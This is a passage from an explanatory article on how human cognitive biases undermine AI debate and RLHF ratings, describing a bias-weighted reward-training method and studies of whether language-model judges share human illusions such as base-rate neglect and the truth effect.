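In a separate comment, Irving calls systematic human bias "a big issue" for debate. Debate is meant to reach the conclusion that people would reach if they could examine every branch of an argument. If people are biased, that conclusion may be wrong even if the debate works as intended.

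### Giving doubtful ratings less weight

Developers can also try to correct for bias when they train on people's ratings. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, change how much a reward model learns from each one. A reward model usually learns from comparisons in which a rater prefers one output, A, to another, B. The standard assumption is that

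probability of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (reward of A − reward of B)))

Here β measures how reliably the rater picks the output with the higher reward. If A's reward is 2 points higher, a rater with β = 1 prefers it 88% of the time, and a rater with β = 0.1 only 55% of the time. The lower β is, the less a comparison reveals about the rewards.

Developers normally use the same β for every comparison. Horter and colleagues instead ask a language model to estimate the probability, D, that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice, and then set

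β = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

The threshold θ determines how suspicious a choice must be before it loses much weight, and k determines how sharply the weight falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a choice with a 20% probability of bias gets a weight of 0.95, and one with an 80% probability gets 0.05. Because D depends on the answer the rater chose, a rater who avoids the lure in a tricky question keeps full weight.

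They tested the method on two collections of questions about known biases, including base-rate neglect. Each question had a right answer and an answer that a particular bias would produce. They simulated human ratings by marking the biased answer as preferred in three out of four comparisons, then trained the language model Mistral 7B on these ratings.

| Right answers after training | Large collection (2,900 test questions) | Small collection (21 test questions) |
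|---|---|---|
| No training on the biased ratings | 42.4% | about 41% |
| Training with the same β for every rating | about 1.7% | 9–10% |
| Training with β adjusted for bias | 67.6% | 49.2% |

With a fixed β, the model gave almost no right answers on the large collection, although a quarter of the ratings had favoured them. Training had taught it to give the answer that usually won, so a bias in most ratings became a bias in nearly all outputs. Adjusting β prevented this. On the small collection, the improvement over the untrained model could be due to chance.

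The method depends on recognising the bias. The model that judged the large collection identified the biased answer in 82.2% of pairs. For the 21 kinds of bias it identified more than 85% of the time, adjusting β raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four on which it did little better than guessing, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge tended to pick the wrong answer, and reversed its scores there. The method therefore needs some items with known answers, and it can't help with an illusion that nobody has identified.

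Giving a wrong rating less weight also doesn't supply the right answer. Some of the simulated ratings always favoured the truth, so the reward model could learn from them once the others counted for less. When the biased ratings outnumbered the sound ones by five to one instead of three to one, accuracy after adjustment fell from 67.6% to 53.5%. If every rater were sure that the ball costs 10 cents, reducing the weight of their ratings would leave nothing in the data to favour the correct answer, 5 cents.

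### Do AI judges share these illusions?

An AI judge could help with all of these remedies if it didn't make the same mistakes as people. In 2023, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski gave OpenAI's models puzzles like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test and questions like the one about Moses. They reported that human-like intuitive errors appeared as the models grew larger but disappeared in ChatGPT.

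In later tests, models mostly do well on puzzles with a clear answer. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025), advanced models outperformed people on the Cognitive Reflection Test and were less prone to most of the biases tested. But GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model had trouble with some, including belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. That weakness matters for a judge that must catch bad arguments for plausible claims. Success on the bat-and-ball problem is weak evidence that a model will resist new lures, because many published texts explain the solution.

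*CogBias* (2026) cites work by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi in which GPT-4, an earlier model, neglected base rates and made the error in the Linda problem about as often as people do. It also cites evidence that natural frequencies reduce base-rate neglect in both language models and people. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes clear parallels to the Moses illusion in language models. These findings conflict with the 2023 report that such errors had disappeared, so it is safer for an auditor to test the model they plan to use than to assume that language models as a class are immune.

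More recently, GPT-5.2 caught errors that many people make. Horter and colleagues showed it pairs of answers from the small collection and asked which was more biased. It identified the biased answer in 98% of pairs, and in more than 93% for each of the eight biases, which included base-rate neglect and the error in the Linda problem. But the researchers had told it that one answer was likely to be biased, which is more help than a judge would have when reviewing an ordinary output. The title of *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) suggests that AI judges may also resist some popular falsehoods better than people.

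According to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), language models reproduce some human biases and also make mistakes that people typically avoid. Combining human and AI judges is therefore most useful where their errors differ. An auditor can measure this difference by giving both the same planted items.

The truth effect shows how much AI judges can differ. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, had four models play users of a social network. Each model saw five feeds of four posts, with one statement repeated in every feed, and then rated that statement and three new ones. In some runs the models rated truth, and in others importance, sentiment or interest, to test whether repetition made a statement seem truer or simply raised every rating. The researchers collected 336,000 ratings.

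| Model | Effect of repetition |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Raised ratings of truth in particular, as in people |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Raised ratings of every kind |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Slightly raised ratings of truth and lowered others |
| GPT-5 nano | Did not change ratings of truth |

All four models are small, so the results may not hold for the larger ones that developers would choose as judges. But the repetition took place within a single conversation, so one precaution is to start a new conversation with an AI judge for every presentation. The judge then has no record of the earlier presentations, whereas a human rater may remember them.
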